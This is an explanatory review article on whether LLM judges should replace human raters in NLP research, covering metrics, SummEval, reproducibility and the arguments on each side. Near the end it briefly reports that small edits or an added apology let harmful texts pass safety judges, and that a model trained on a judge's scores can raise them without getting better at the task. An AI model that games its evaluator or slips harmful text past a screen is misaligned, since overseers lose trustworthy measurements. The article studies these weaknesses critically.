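# Should LLM judges replace human raters in NLP research?

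## How NLP research uses human raters and LLM judges

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Much NLP research is on natural language generation (NLG), which means building systems that write text, such as summaries of news articles, translations, answers to questions or replies in a conversation. Researchers have to show that a system's texts are good, or at least better than those of earlier systems, so they have long paid people to read and rate them. Since 2023 they have increasingly used large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do the rating. An LLM judge is an LLM that researchers prompt to score, rank or compare texts, either in place of human raters or alongside them. Researchers now disagree about whether LLM judges should replace human raters.

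### Why generated text needs rating

A spam filter is easy to evaluate because every message has a right answer. But two people can summarise the same article well and share hardly a phrase, so a summary can't be checked against a single right answer.

The field took up this problem late. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, reviewed the 25 papers from the 1990 conference on language generation and found that none included a structured quantitative test. They relied on arguments from linguistics or engineering instead. By 2010 measurement was normal, and the standard automatic metrics were BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summarisation. Both count the words and word sequences that a system's text shares with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU is roughly the share of the system's word sequences that also occur in the reference, while ROUGE is roughly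 the share of the reference's word sequences that also occur in the system's text.

Suppose the reference reads "The guard slipped on a manhole cover". The output "The guard slipped on a banana skin" matches five of the seven words, though it gets the fact wrong. A correct paraphrase, "A soldier lost his footing on a metal lid", matches only two. For longer texts, *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) points out that ROUGE also doesn't measure narrative flow, grammar or factual correctness. Reiter adds that closeness to the reference is the wrong thing to measure if a text may be better than the reference. This matters more now that some LLM texts are as good as human ones or better.

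### One evaluation by people

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) reports a human evaluation that later work on LLM judges has reused many times. Raters scored 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Written instructions defined four qualities: coherence (the quality of the sentences taken together), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (the quality of the individual sentences), and relevance (whether the summary keeps the important content and little else). A rater saw the article with its summaries in groups of five, in random order, and scored each summary from 1 to 5 on each quality.

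Five crowdworkers and three experts rated every summary. The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. They needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%, and they earned about 12 dollars an hour. The experts had all written academic work on summarisation. After a first round, the experts reviewed their scores that differed by more than two points, this time seeing what the others had given.

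Each summary's score is the mean of the three experts' scores, and each system's score is the mean over all 100 articles. For coherence, BART, a model from 2019, scored 4.18, and an older design called the pointer generator scored 3.29. The human-written references scored 3.26, partly because the makers of the dataset had built many of them by pasting bullet points together. A metric that rewards similarity to these references therefore favors summaries that resemble texts the experts rated less coherent than BART's.

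### The same task for an LLM judge

An LLM judge gets much the same instructions as human raters, in the form of a prompt. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, divide the usual prompt into four parts: a description of the task, a definition of the quality with its rating criteria, the text itself, and a closing line that asks for the rating. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) reprints a prompt for rating the coherence of summaries of the SummEval articles. The prompt repeats the human raters' definition of coherence nearly word for word, lists three steps (read the article, compare the summary with it, assign a score from 1 to 5), and ends with a form that has space only for a number.

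A short program then extracts the number from the reply, which is easy when the reply is just "4" and harder when the model writes a paragraph first. The form of the reply also affects the score. ChatGPT's coherence ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.34 when Chiang and Lee allowed only a number, and at 0.64 when they asked for an analysis first. Because an LLM picks its words partly at random, the same prompt can produce different numbers. Chiang and Lee therefore sampled 20 replies for each text and took the mean, so fourteen 4s and six 3s would give 3.7. Researchers then average the texts' scores into system scores, as they do with human ratings.

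LLM judges are attractive because they cost much less than human raters. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) reports a cost of about $3.20 for one pass over all 1,600 summaries, and puts human evaluation at 10 to 20 times as much. That multiple is surely too low. Even 20 times as much is only $64, which at SummEval's rate of $12 an hour pays for a little over five hours of work, or 12 seconds for each summary and its article.

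The model's task differs slightly from the human raters' task, even though the wording may be the same. SummEval's raters saw several summaries of one article together, including the reference, and the experts could reconsider their scores after seeing each other's. The reprinted prompt gives the model one summary at a time.

### What makes a score trustworthy

Both procedures end in a table of averages, and several separate things can be wrong with it.

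In *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, Belz (2021) borrowed two terms from metrology, the science of measurement. Repeatability is how close measurements are when taken under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how close they are when conditions change. Belz illustrated both with an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. One member of staff weighed it twice in 2021 on the same pocket scales and read 87.47 and 87.37 grams. Readings by different people, on different scales and in different decades, with a cleaning in between, ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams. For ratings, repeatability means that a rater who gives a summary a 4 today gives it a 4 tomorrow, or that a model gives it the same score when it gets the same prompt again. Reproducibility means that a second team, with new raters or at a later date, gets the same scores, rankings or conclusions.

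Validity is whether a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. One SummEval summary ended a sentence with "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, since its facts were right. The crowdworkers gave it 3.2 for consistency, and Fabbri and colleagues concluded that they had mistaken the repetition for a factual error. A second group of crowdworkers might well give it 3.2 too, but that score would still not measure factual consistency.

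Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which raters of the same texts agree. Researchers usually correct it for chance, because two raters who each label 90% of texts "good" at random would still agree on about 82% of them. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. SummEval's crowdworkers reached 0.49 and its experts 0.41. The experts reached 0.71 in the second round, but by then they had seen one another's scores, so their ratings were not independent. The scheme also does not transfer easily to other studies. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in many languages, tried the same four qualities with its own raters and found agreement close to zero.

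Meta-evaluation is the testing of an evaluation method, usually by correlating its scores with human ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together, and 0 that they are unrelated. The result depends on whether one compares scores text by text (the item level) or compares the average scores of whole systems (the system level). In this invented case, two systems have written two texts each:

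| | Human score | LLM judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| System A, text 1 | 5 | 3 |
| System A, text 2 | 3 | 5 |
| System B, text 1 | 3 | 1 |
| System B, text 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of system A | 4 | 4 |
| Average of system B | 2 | 2 |

The judge matches the people exactly at the system level, but the item-level correlation is zero, and within each system the judge gives the higher score to the text that the people liked less. The two levels can also diverge in real data. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, Shimorina (2018) found that sentence-level and system-level analyses of the same metrics gave inconsistent results.

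Meta-evaluation has also shown that word overlap falls short in practice. At the system level, Fabbri and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.25 between the most basic form of ROUGE and the experts' coherence scores, and 0.12 for BLEU. ROUGE did better on consistency, at 0.53. For individual summaries, *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) reports ROUGE correlations of 0.18 for coherence and 0.08 for fluency. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was near zero for pairs of systems whose scores differed by the small amounts that papers usually report.

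### What the ratings are for

People who argue about LLM judges often have different uses in mind. One is during development, when a team needs to know within minutes whether a change helped. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, call cheap automatic metrics a structural necessity at this stage, because no team can afford a human evaluation at every step. Hardly anybody proposes returning to human raters here. A bad judge can still mislead the team for a while, but a proper evaluation at the end may catch the error.

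The second job of human raters and LLM judges is to evaluate the finished system. A paper's main claim is typically that its system writes better summaries or more helpful replies than the alternatives, and the ratings are the evidence. Errors in these ratings enter the literature, and other teams build on them.

Third, researchers use ratings to validate other evaluation methods. SummEval is now mostly useful for this purpose. A team with a new metric compares its scores with the experts' scores, and others adopt the metric if the correlation is high enough. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), researchers first validated most metrics against human judgements on one particular task, and practitioners then used such metrics to develop systems without human feedback. A fault in the ratings therefore affects every metric that passes the test. If the ratings came from an LLM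 judge, agreement with them would show only that one automatic method resembles another.

So an argument that is sound for the first job may be worthless for the third. For example, researchers can reasonably use an LLM judge many times a day during development because it is cheap to run and usually right, but that is a poor reason to let it define which answers count as right.

### How far replacement has gone

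Reiter complains that many researchers use LLM judges without checking that they work for the case at hand. In January 2026, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues measured this practice in *Order in the Evaluation Court*. They collected 14,171 papers from four NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three open-weight LLMs, whose parameters anyone can download and run, classified each paper from its text by whether it involved text generation, automatic metrics, an LLM judge or human evaluation. The team took the majority answer in each category and used a fourth model to check it. They then excluded tasks such as code generation and mathematical reasoning, where a program can test the output, and kept the 30 most frequent remaining tasks, which left 3,334 papers.

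The study relies on LLMs as annotators. To test them, eleven NLP researchers reviewed 110 of the papers. The LLMs' final answers matched theirs 95% of the time on LLM judges and 90% on human evaluation, but only 77% on whether a paper was about text generation. Nearly all the errors were false positives, so the counts may be somewhat high.

In dialogue research, more than 40% of the 2025 papers used an LLM judge. The method was still rare in machine translation, with 31 papers in six years. Human evaluation had fallen substantially in question answering since 2021, and it slipped in dialogue and summarisation between 2024 and 2025. Yang and colleagues revised the study for publication in October 2026 as *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, which gives totals for all tasks. The share of papers using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation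 fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025.

Two findings suggest that LLM judges are not simply replacing human raters. With year, task and conference held constant, papers that used an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to also report a human evaluation. Schmidtová and colleagues, who searched 24,291 papers for phrases that indicate human evaluation instead of having LLMs read them, found no decline, with the share of papers reporting it staying between 34% and 42% every year since 2018. However, their collection leaves out workshops and smaller conferences after 2022. Workshop papers report human evaluation less often, so this change in the sample could hide a modest fall.

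Most NLP papers that use an LLM judge also use human evaluation. Schmidtová and colleagues found human evaluation in 61% of the papers with an LLM judge, and the figure in Yang and colleagues' data is 433 of 679, or 64%. In both datasets, more than a third of these papers used the judge instead of human raters.

Of the 433 papers that used both methods, only 254 reported how far the LLM judge agreed with the human raters. Most of the other 179 had asked both about at least one common quality, so they could have reported a comparison. Of all 679 papers with an LLM judge, 425 (63%) gave no such check. Some of these may have relied on published tests of the same judge on the same task, which give some assurance but less than a direct check. Schmidtová and colleagues report a higher figure, with 86% of the papers that use both methods mentioning some validation or manual checking, but their search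 counted any mention, whereas Yang and colleagues looked for an explicit comparison.

Before LLM judges existed, researchers also used automatic metrics without checking them against human ratings. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of how papers used these earlier metrics, found that most papers either had no human evaluation or did not check whether the metrics agreed with it.

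Where authors did compare LLM judges with human raters, agreement was middling. In the January version, mean correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.71 for overall quality, depending on the statistic, and from 0.35 to 0.54 for coherence, and were about 0.35 for fluency. These averages are less reliable than the counts of papers. A single model extracted them, and when nine researchers repeated the work on a sample of 90 papers, they found about 14 values in each paper with a comparison, while the model had found about four. Converting the papers from PDF had destroyed most of the tables, where authors put their results for single qualities. Overall scores survived because authors also mention them in the text. For the revised version, Yang and colleagues used values that people had collected by hand from 70 papers. Correlations were again moderately high for overall quality, and medians were near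 or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, with a wide spread from paper to paper.

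## The case for replacing human raters

In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave LLMs the same instructions, texts and questions as human raters and compared the answers. When they submitted the paper in January 2023, before their study of rating prompts, they knew of no earlier paper that had proposed using LLMs as an alternative to human raters.

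### Three teachers and four models

The texts were 400 short stories, each cut to under 150 words. People wrote 200 of them in response to prompts on a Reddit forum. GPT-2, a model from 2019, wrote the other 200 from the same prompts after further training on the forum's stories. Raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, cohesiveness (how well the sentences fit together), likability, and relevance to the prompt.

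Chiang and Lee hired three certified English teachers through a freelancing site as their human raters. They avoided Mechanical Turk because Karpinska and colleagues had found in 2021 that its workers could not tell GPT-2's stories from human ones, while English teachers clearly preferred the human ones. The stories therefore made a good test, because a competent rater should prefer those written by humans.

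Two of the models, T0 and text-curie-001, were fairly small. The other two were text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and ChatGPT. The table shows how much higher each evaluator scored the human stories, on average, than GPT-2's:

| | Grammar | Cohesiveness | Likability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| T0 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
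| text-curie-001 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.85 | 1.27 |

Only the two stronger models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, preferred the human-written stories on all four qualities, as the teachers did. Text-davinci-003's preference was statistically significant but small. ChatGPT's was about as large as the teachers', except on grammar, where it was much larger.

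Agreement was weaker for individual stories. Chiang and Lee compared text-davinci-003's ratings with the teachers' average using Kendall's tau, which is the share of story pairs that the two order the same way minus the share they order differently. Tau ranged from 0.12 for the grammar of GPT-2's stories to 0.43 for their relevance. Ignoring ties, the model and the teachers ordered between 56% and 72% of pairs the same way, while guessing would give 50%.

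The teachers also agreed weakly with one another. Correlations between pairs of teachers were 0.15 to 0.25 on grammar, 0.09 to 0.12 on likability and about 0.4 on relevance. The model agreed with the teachers less than they agreed with one another on grammar and cohesiveness, about as much on relevance, and more on likability. The comparison slightly favors the model, because it was compared with the average of three teachers, which is less noisy than one teacher's ratings. Still, anyone who rejects the model for a correlation of 0.2 on likability has to explain why a teacher with a correlation of 0.1 is acceptable.

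The results also held up when Chiang and Lee varied the set-up. They told text-davinci-003 that it was a hired human worker, asked it to explain its ratings, and changed the randomness of its answers. The average ratings moved by at most about a quarter of a point, and the human-written stories always scored higher. Chiang and Lee also showed the teachers ChatGPT's ratings and explanations for four stories, saying they came from another teacher. The teachers mostly found them reasonable, though one objected that punctuation isn't part of grammar.

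A second task used news headlines in which one of three algorithms had swapped words for synonyms to fool a text classifier. Such headlines often read badly. ChatGPT rated the altered headlines more leniently than the teachers did, but both rated them far below the originals and found the same algorithm the least damaging.

### Four arguments and their concessions

Chiang and Lee draw four arguments from this. The first is that LLM evaluation is easier to reproduce, because another team can run the same model with the same settings but would struggle to hire the same people. They concede that nobody can repeat the evaluation if a provider updates or withdraws the model.

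Their second argument is that a model rates each text independently of the ones before it. People compare a text with those they have just read, and the teachers reported needing five to ten stories to settle into a standard. With an LLM judge, experimenters don't have to worry about the order of the texts. But Chiang and Lee admit that researchers may want raters to calibrate their scores against other texts, and they conclude that whether to allow this is a choice of experimental design.

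LLM judges are also cheaper and faster. In Chiang and Lee's study, one teacher charged $140 to rate 200 stories, and the best model available through OpenAI's API did it for under $5. At the teacher's rate, having all three teachers rate all 400 stories would cost $840, which is a lot for a student who wants to test one more version of a system. The human evaluation took over a week, including recruitment, while the model needed a few hours. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) reports a similar saving in time, citing a study by Croxford and colleagues in which LLM evaluation of clinical texts took 96% less time than expert evaluation. Chiang and Lee recommend LLM judges only while a system is under development, and human evaluation before its release.

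The last argument is that models can spare people from reading violent or hateful texts, though a model may refuse to rate them.

Chiang and Lee also list general weaknesses. LLMs get facts wrong, and training them to be harmless can bias their ratings. ChatGPT, for instance, tended to give violent or rude stories low likability scores. Chiang and Lee reply that human raters have biases as well. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the two sets of biases are equally large or favor the same systems.

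### The reproducibility argument

Of the four, reproducibility is the argument that would justify replacement even if human raters were free. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. The result of an evaluation should not depend on who carries it out or when.
2. Human evaluations often fall short of this, because a second team will have different raters, and even the same raters may answer differently once they have seen the task.
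3. LLM evaluations can meet the standard, because a second team can use the same model, prompt, settings and random seed.
4. The LLM judge measures the intended quality at least as well as the human raters whom it would replace.

The conclusion is that researchers should use LLM judges instead of human raters. Chiang and Lee assert the second and third premises and designed their experiment to support the fourth. They do not draw the conclusion, and say they do not want researchers to eliminate human evaluation.

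The argument fails without the fourth premise. A program that gave every text a 3 would be perfectly reproducible and useless.

The second premise has some support in Chiang and Lee's own data. Their first three teachers read GPT-2's stories before the human ones. At the request of reviewers, they hired three new teachers, who read the stories in mixed order. The human stories' lead shrank from 0.20 points to 0.01 on grammar and from 1.19 to 0.57 on likability. The general conclusion held, but a paper about grammar alone would have had to report a different result. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), who organise repeat studies, write in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* that repeats often fail to confirm the original findings.

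The third premise is true of a model that a team can store and run itself. Such models used to be worse judges than the best proprietary ones, but *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) found only a small gap between proprietary models and large open ones in how well they matched human judgements, and described this as promising for reproducibility.

However, the second and third premises rely on different tests for models and people. Running the same model again with the same settings tests only repeatability, whereas hiring new raters tests reproducibility. The equivalent for LLM judges would be to switch to another model, and on that test the models in Chiang and Lee's experiment did no better than people. The first group of teachers gave the human-written stories 3.78 for likability and the second group gave them 3.46, while text-davinci-003 gave them 3.99 and ChatGPT 2.44. Chiang and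 Lee reply that such differences are harmless as long as one evaluator scores all the systems in a comparison. That is right for rankings within a paper, but researchers cannot compare scores across papers unless the field settles on one judge.

Another argument for LLM judges is that they can make evaluations more transparent. Researchers can publish the exact prompt, the model version, the settings and every reply. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which offers guidelines for evaluating search systems, recommends routinely reporting the model version, prompts and settings. If the model is open-weight, anyone can run the same evaluator on new texts. Researchers can publish the instructions and ratings from a human evaluation too, and Chiang and Lee printed their instructions and screenshots of the forms. But a reader can't ask the same teacher to rate a different story. In practice,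 many researchers don't publish even the instructions and ratings. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of papers on long-form text generation, looked at studies that used human ratings to test LLM judges, where reliable ratings matter most, and found no obvious improvement in how they reported the human evaluation.

### Judges that correlate better than people do

*Ask Me Like I'm Human* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) provides the boldest evidence for the fourth premise, reporting that the best LLMs predict the average human rating far better than individual human raters do.

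Their main data come from WebNLG 2020, a competition for systems that turn database facts into sentences. For example, a system might receive a subject, a relation and an object, and have to write that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk had rated 17 sets of outputs for 178 inputs. Three workers scored each text from 0 to 100 on five qualities. Three of the qualities concern whether the text covers all the facts, adds no others, and states them correctly. The other two are fluency and text structure, which includes grammar.

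Huidrom and Belz gave the crowdworkers' instructions to three open-weight models word for word, including the request to move a slider, which a model can't do. They also tried two shorter prompts of the usual kind, with and without definitions of the qualities. These are the correlations with the average human scores under the original instructions:

| | One human rater | Command R+ (largest model) | Average of the three models |
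|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Data coverage | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Relevance | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Fluency | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Text structure | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, did less well, reaching only 0.49 on text structure under the same instructions and 0.16 with the short prompt that included definitions. Huidrom and Belz conclude that human instructions work better than conventional prompts in all scenarios, but in their own figures for fluency and text structure, the average of the three models was slightly better with either of the short prompts.

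A model can agree with the average human rating better than individual raters do, because a single rater is a noisy guide to that average. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a text's true quality and the rater's personal error, and that the two vary equally across texts. One rater then correlates with the average of two others at only 0.58. A judge whose scores correlate at 0.8 with true quality, and whose errors are unrelated to the raters', would correlate with that average at 0.65, higher than any individual rater. In this example, the judge measures true quality nearly as well as the average of two raters, but less well than the average of three, which would correlate with it at 0.87.

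Beating individual raters isn't enough to show that an LLM judge can replace a panel. Huidrom and Belz recommend an LLM over a small number of human raters. Their result supports this for a single rater, but whether it holds for three depends on how noisy the raters are.

The gap between 0.69 and 0.97 also calls for caution because the models' correlations compare average scores for whole systems, and the figure for one human rater may not. Huidrom and Belz do not say whether it does. It probably doesn't, because a rater's errors on single texts should largely cancel out over 178 texts, which would make a system-level correlation much higher.

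The other reason is that four of the 17 systems were much worse than the rest. Their average human scores for correctness were between 74 and 81, while the others scored between 88 and 95. The models separated the two groups easily. Among the 13 better systems, the published averages for correctness give a correlation of only about 0.59 between the three models and the crowdworkers. That is still useful, but a researcher with a new system usually wants to know whether it beats a good rival, and 0.59 is more relevant to that question than 0.97.

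Huidrom and Belz also looked at summaries of basketball games. Two teams had repeated the same human evaluation of these summaries and got contradictory results, with a correlation of −0.59 between their coherence scores. Two combinations of LLMs agreed almost perfectly with one team and disagreed with the other.

Huidrom and Belz pursued this in a companion paper, *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (2025). It covers three studies, each with an original human evaluation, one repeat that confirmed it and one that did not. For all twelve combinations of eight open-weight models, the LLM judgements matched the original and the confirming repeat better than the other repeat, though less clearly for grammar in basketball summaries. Huidrom and Belz suggest that LLM judgements may be closer to the views of the whole population because the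 models learn from so much text, while a handful of raters can be an unlucky sample. They also suspect mistakes in some of the repeats, such as a reversed sign in the analysis. Belz and colleagues adopted the method in the 2025 round of their reproduction project, but warned that a repeat is not necessarily a bad study if its results differ from the LLM judgements.

This is a good use for LLM judges, and it somewhat weakens the idea that human ratings are always the standard. It is weaker evidence for replacing human raters, because in all three studies two of the three human evaluations already agreed, and a reader could have identified the one that differed without an LLM. Huidrom and Belz themselves write that researchers must test LLM judges against human ratings again for each new task or domain, which brings back the expense of human rating, which the judges were supposed to remove.

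### Replacement in practice

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues for combining LLM judges with human raters and describes replacement as the dominant framing in LLM evaluation. Outright defences of replacement are harder to find. The best known comes from research on search engines, where Upadhyay and colleagues claimed that LLMs can fully replace the people who judge whether a document is relevant. Clarke and Dietz (2024) reject this claim in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*. In 2026, researchers more often argue for replacement just for their own data, testing a judge on a small part of it and then letting the judge rate the rest.

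*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) offers typical evidence for replacing human raters. The study needed ratings of written descriptions of what single neurons do. Three graduate students in NLP and an LLM judge each rated 50 examples for each of two tasks, and on both tasks the judge passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human annotator. The paper concluded that LLM judges could reliably substitute for human annotators. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) relies on a similar check with five experts. Agreement between the judge and the experts, corrected for chance, was between 0.77 and 0.84 on three measures. Each figure was within the range for pairs of experts, though one was at the very bottom of it.

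Some authors go further and report that the judge did better than the experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an LLM judge compared pairs of research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The test used only ten pairs, and the uncertainty range for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%, which includes 58%, so the judge's lead may be due to chance.

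*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a larger gap. Its judge correlated at 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158. This again compares the judge's agreement with an average to the agreement between individuals. For a fairer comparison, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) holds out one rater and measures that person's agreement with the combined score of the others. If the 16 experts are about equally reliable, a correlation of 0.158 between pairs implies that one expert would correlate with the average of the other 15 at roughly 0.34. The judge's lead shrinks by about a third but remains large. However, nearly all the scores were close to the maximum, so there was little variation on which raters could agree.

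The strength of this case depends on which raters an LLM judge would replace. Text-davinci-003 could tell GPT-2's stories from human ones, which Mechanical Turk workers could not do. Even Reiter (2024), in *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?*, accepts that LLMs can replace crowdworkers in most evaluations that ask them to rate texts on a scale, which may be the most common kind in NLP. He does not extend this to careful annotation by experts or to studies of a system's real-world effects.

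The most ambitious argument for replacement extends to experts. A 2025 article in *ACM Queue*, a magazine for software developers, points out that AI can surpass human experts at some tasks, and that experts then no longer provide a gold standard for measuring it. This problem for human evaluation will affect more tasks as models improve. But it also undermines the usual evidence for LLM judges, their agreement with people. If experts can no longer tell which of two answers is better, their agreement with a judge can't show that the judge is right. Supporters of LLM judges would then need some other test, such as whether a program runs or a prediction comes true.

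## The case for keeping human raters, and for dividing the work

Researchers who want to keep human raters make three claims: that people's reactions are what an evaluation should measure, that nobody has shown LLM judges to measure quality properly, and that someone must be accountable for a judgement. Hardly anyone argues that LLM judges are useless, but even a flawless one would address only the second claim.

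### Readers' reactions as the thing measured

When Chiang and Lee asked ChatGPT how enjoyable a story was, it sometimes replied that an AI cannot experience enjoyment. They repeated the question until it gave a number. A teacher who rates a story 4 for likability is reporting how much they liked it, whereas ChatGPT's 4 is at best a prediction of how much readers would like it.

People build NLP systems for human users, and qualities such as enjoyment or trust consist of those users' reactions. Chiang and Lee give much the same reason for calling human evaluation essential. An LLM judge predicts these reactions, much as a forecast predicts the result of an opinion poll. Its predictions can be accurate, but researchers have to collect human ratings to find out.

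This is right about enjoyment, but not about every quality researchers ask about. A summary with a wrong date is wrong even if every reader believes it. Human raters are only a way of measuring factual accuracy, so a better method could replace them.

The best reply to this argument is that raters are seldom the users. Reiter points out that students, colleagues and crowdworkers are unlikely to represent the people who will use a system. He judges an evaluation by how well it predicts the quality real users would perceive. By that standard, a crowdworker's rating is also a prediction, and possibly a worse one than an LLM's. Panels are also small, and their averages can shift when the raters change, as they did between Chiang and Lee's two groups of teachers. Raters' backgrounds matter too. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of data from marginalised communities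 in which annotators who knew about gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who did not.

The argument from purpose implies that ratings are not enough. *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (Reiter, 2025) describes a trial of a system that wrote personalised letters urging smokers to quit. Reiter's team randomly divided 2,553 smokers into three groups, which received a personalised letter, a standard letter or just a note of thanks. Six months later the team asked who had quit and checked the answers with a saliva test. The personalised letters had not worked, which no rating of the letters by a person or a model could have established. The standard letter had the highest quitting rate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

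Simulated users aren't a safe substitute for human ones either. Reiter cites a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues in which LLMs handled health queries well when they were given the scenario directly or talked to a user played by another LLM. They did much worse with human users, who often described their problems confusingly.

Yet NLP researchers almost never run such studies. Reiter searched 105,850 papers in the field's main archive and found 45 that measured a deployed system's effects. His keywords had missed four of ten known examples in an earlier check, so he estimates that the true share is about 0.1%. The argument from purpose therefore gives good reason to study users, but it does not do much to defend the crowdworker panels that LLM judges mostly replace.

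### Four assumptions about LLM judges

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument about measurement in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. They use measurement theory, which social scientists developed to turn abstract ideas such as democracy into scores. The theory distinguishes several kinds of validity. Scores have convergent validity if they correlate with an accepted measure of the same quality, and discriminant validity if they don't measure some other quality instead. Face validity means only that they look plausible. Chehbouni and colleagues complain that researchers have tested LLM judges mainly for convergent and face validity. They examine four assumptions behind the use of these judges.

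The usual evidence that LLM judges can stand in for human judgement is a correlation with human ratings, but those ratings may be poor. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluations, which found vague instructions and inconsistent or missing definitions of the qualities being rated.

Researchers also often ask the judge a different question from the one human raters answered. SummEval's raters scored the fluency of individual sentences from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries. One later study gave its judge a three-point scale that also covered spelling and word choice. Another kept the original definition but labelled the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A third asked for a score from 1 to 10, or for the more fluent of two summaries, and didn't define fluency. If such a judge's scores correlate with the experts', it is hard to say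 what the two sets of scores have in common.

This objection applies to human evaluation at least as much. If human ratings are too inconsistent to validate a judge, they are also too inconsistent to support a paper's claim that its system is better. The objection is therefore a reason to improve both kinds of evaluation, by defining the quality being rated properly and giving people and models the same definition.

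**LLM judges are capable evaluators.** The objections to this claim are more specific to LLMs. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models often apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and that they confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. Some judges favor the answer in a particular position, or a longer one. After small changes to harmful texts, some safety judges, which are models that screen text for harm, passed up to 100% of the texts as harmless. In another study, adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could be enough to make a judge pass it as harmless.

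Human raters have some of the same faults. SummEval's crowdworkers mistook repetition for factual error, and Chiang and Lee's teachers needed several stories to settle on a standard. Researchers can also correct for an LLM judge's known faults, for example by showing it each pair of answers in both orders. The tricks that fool safety judges matter less when a team evaluates its own system in good faith, but a system trained on a judge's scores may pick them up without anyone intending it.

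Experiments, including large collections such as JUDGE-BENCH, can test whether LLM judges are capable enough. Results can differ even within law. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for help with legal briefs, had an LLM judge and human assessors score summaries of legal arguments, then collected ratings of those scores. The judge's scores received an average rating of 4.6 out of 5, while the human assessors' scores received average ratings between 2.4 and 4.2. However, the human studies were small, and the judge attached a justification to each score. If the people rating the scores saw these justifications, some of the judge's lead may be due to persuasive writing.

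*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It gave GPT-4o several LLMs' answers to a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, together with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o scored every answer higher than the human examining committee did. The two roughly agreed on style and language, but GPT-4o gave much higher scores for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, which matter most in a legal text. This is a serious failure, because GPT-4o had been given the correct analysis. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

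LLM judges scale, and researchers now use them to produce training data and steer training as well as to score finished systems. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this makes training and testing harder to separate. A model can learn what the judge rewards and improve its score without improving at the task. They add that many models have memorised parts of public benchmarks, so a judge may do well on SummEval partly because SummEval was in its training data.

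The worry about training is convincing when the same judge both trains and tests a system, but much less so when a team uses a judge once, on texts from a system that never learned from it. Human votes don't prevent gaming either. Chatbot Arena ranks models by its users' votes, and it is one of Chehbouni and colleagues' main examples of a compromised leaderboard, because companies could test models privately and withdraw the ones that did badly.

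Chehbouni and colleagues accept that LLM judges generally save money, but object that researchers consider only the money. They mention the energy and water that large models consume, the risk that judges reproduce social biases, and the loss of income for crowdworkers. They compare the enthusiasm for LLM judges with the early enthusiasm for Mechanical Turk, which researchers also praised as cheap and scalable before data quality fell and evidence of very low pay accumulated. The comparison is a fair warning about cheap methods but an odd argument for keeping human raters, since the method that went wrong was human rating.

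Replacing human raters also loses what *LLJ Cards* calls "good friction". A human evaluation forces researchers to write instructions, decide who is qualified, and deal with raters who don't understand the task. With an LLM judge, they can skip all this and still get a number. That ease makes LLM judges attractive, but it also removes a chance to notice that nobody has defined the quality being measured.

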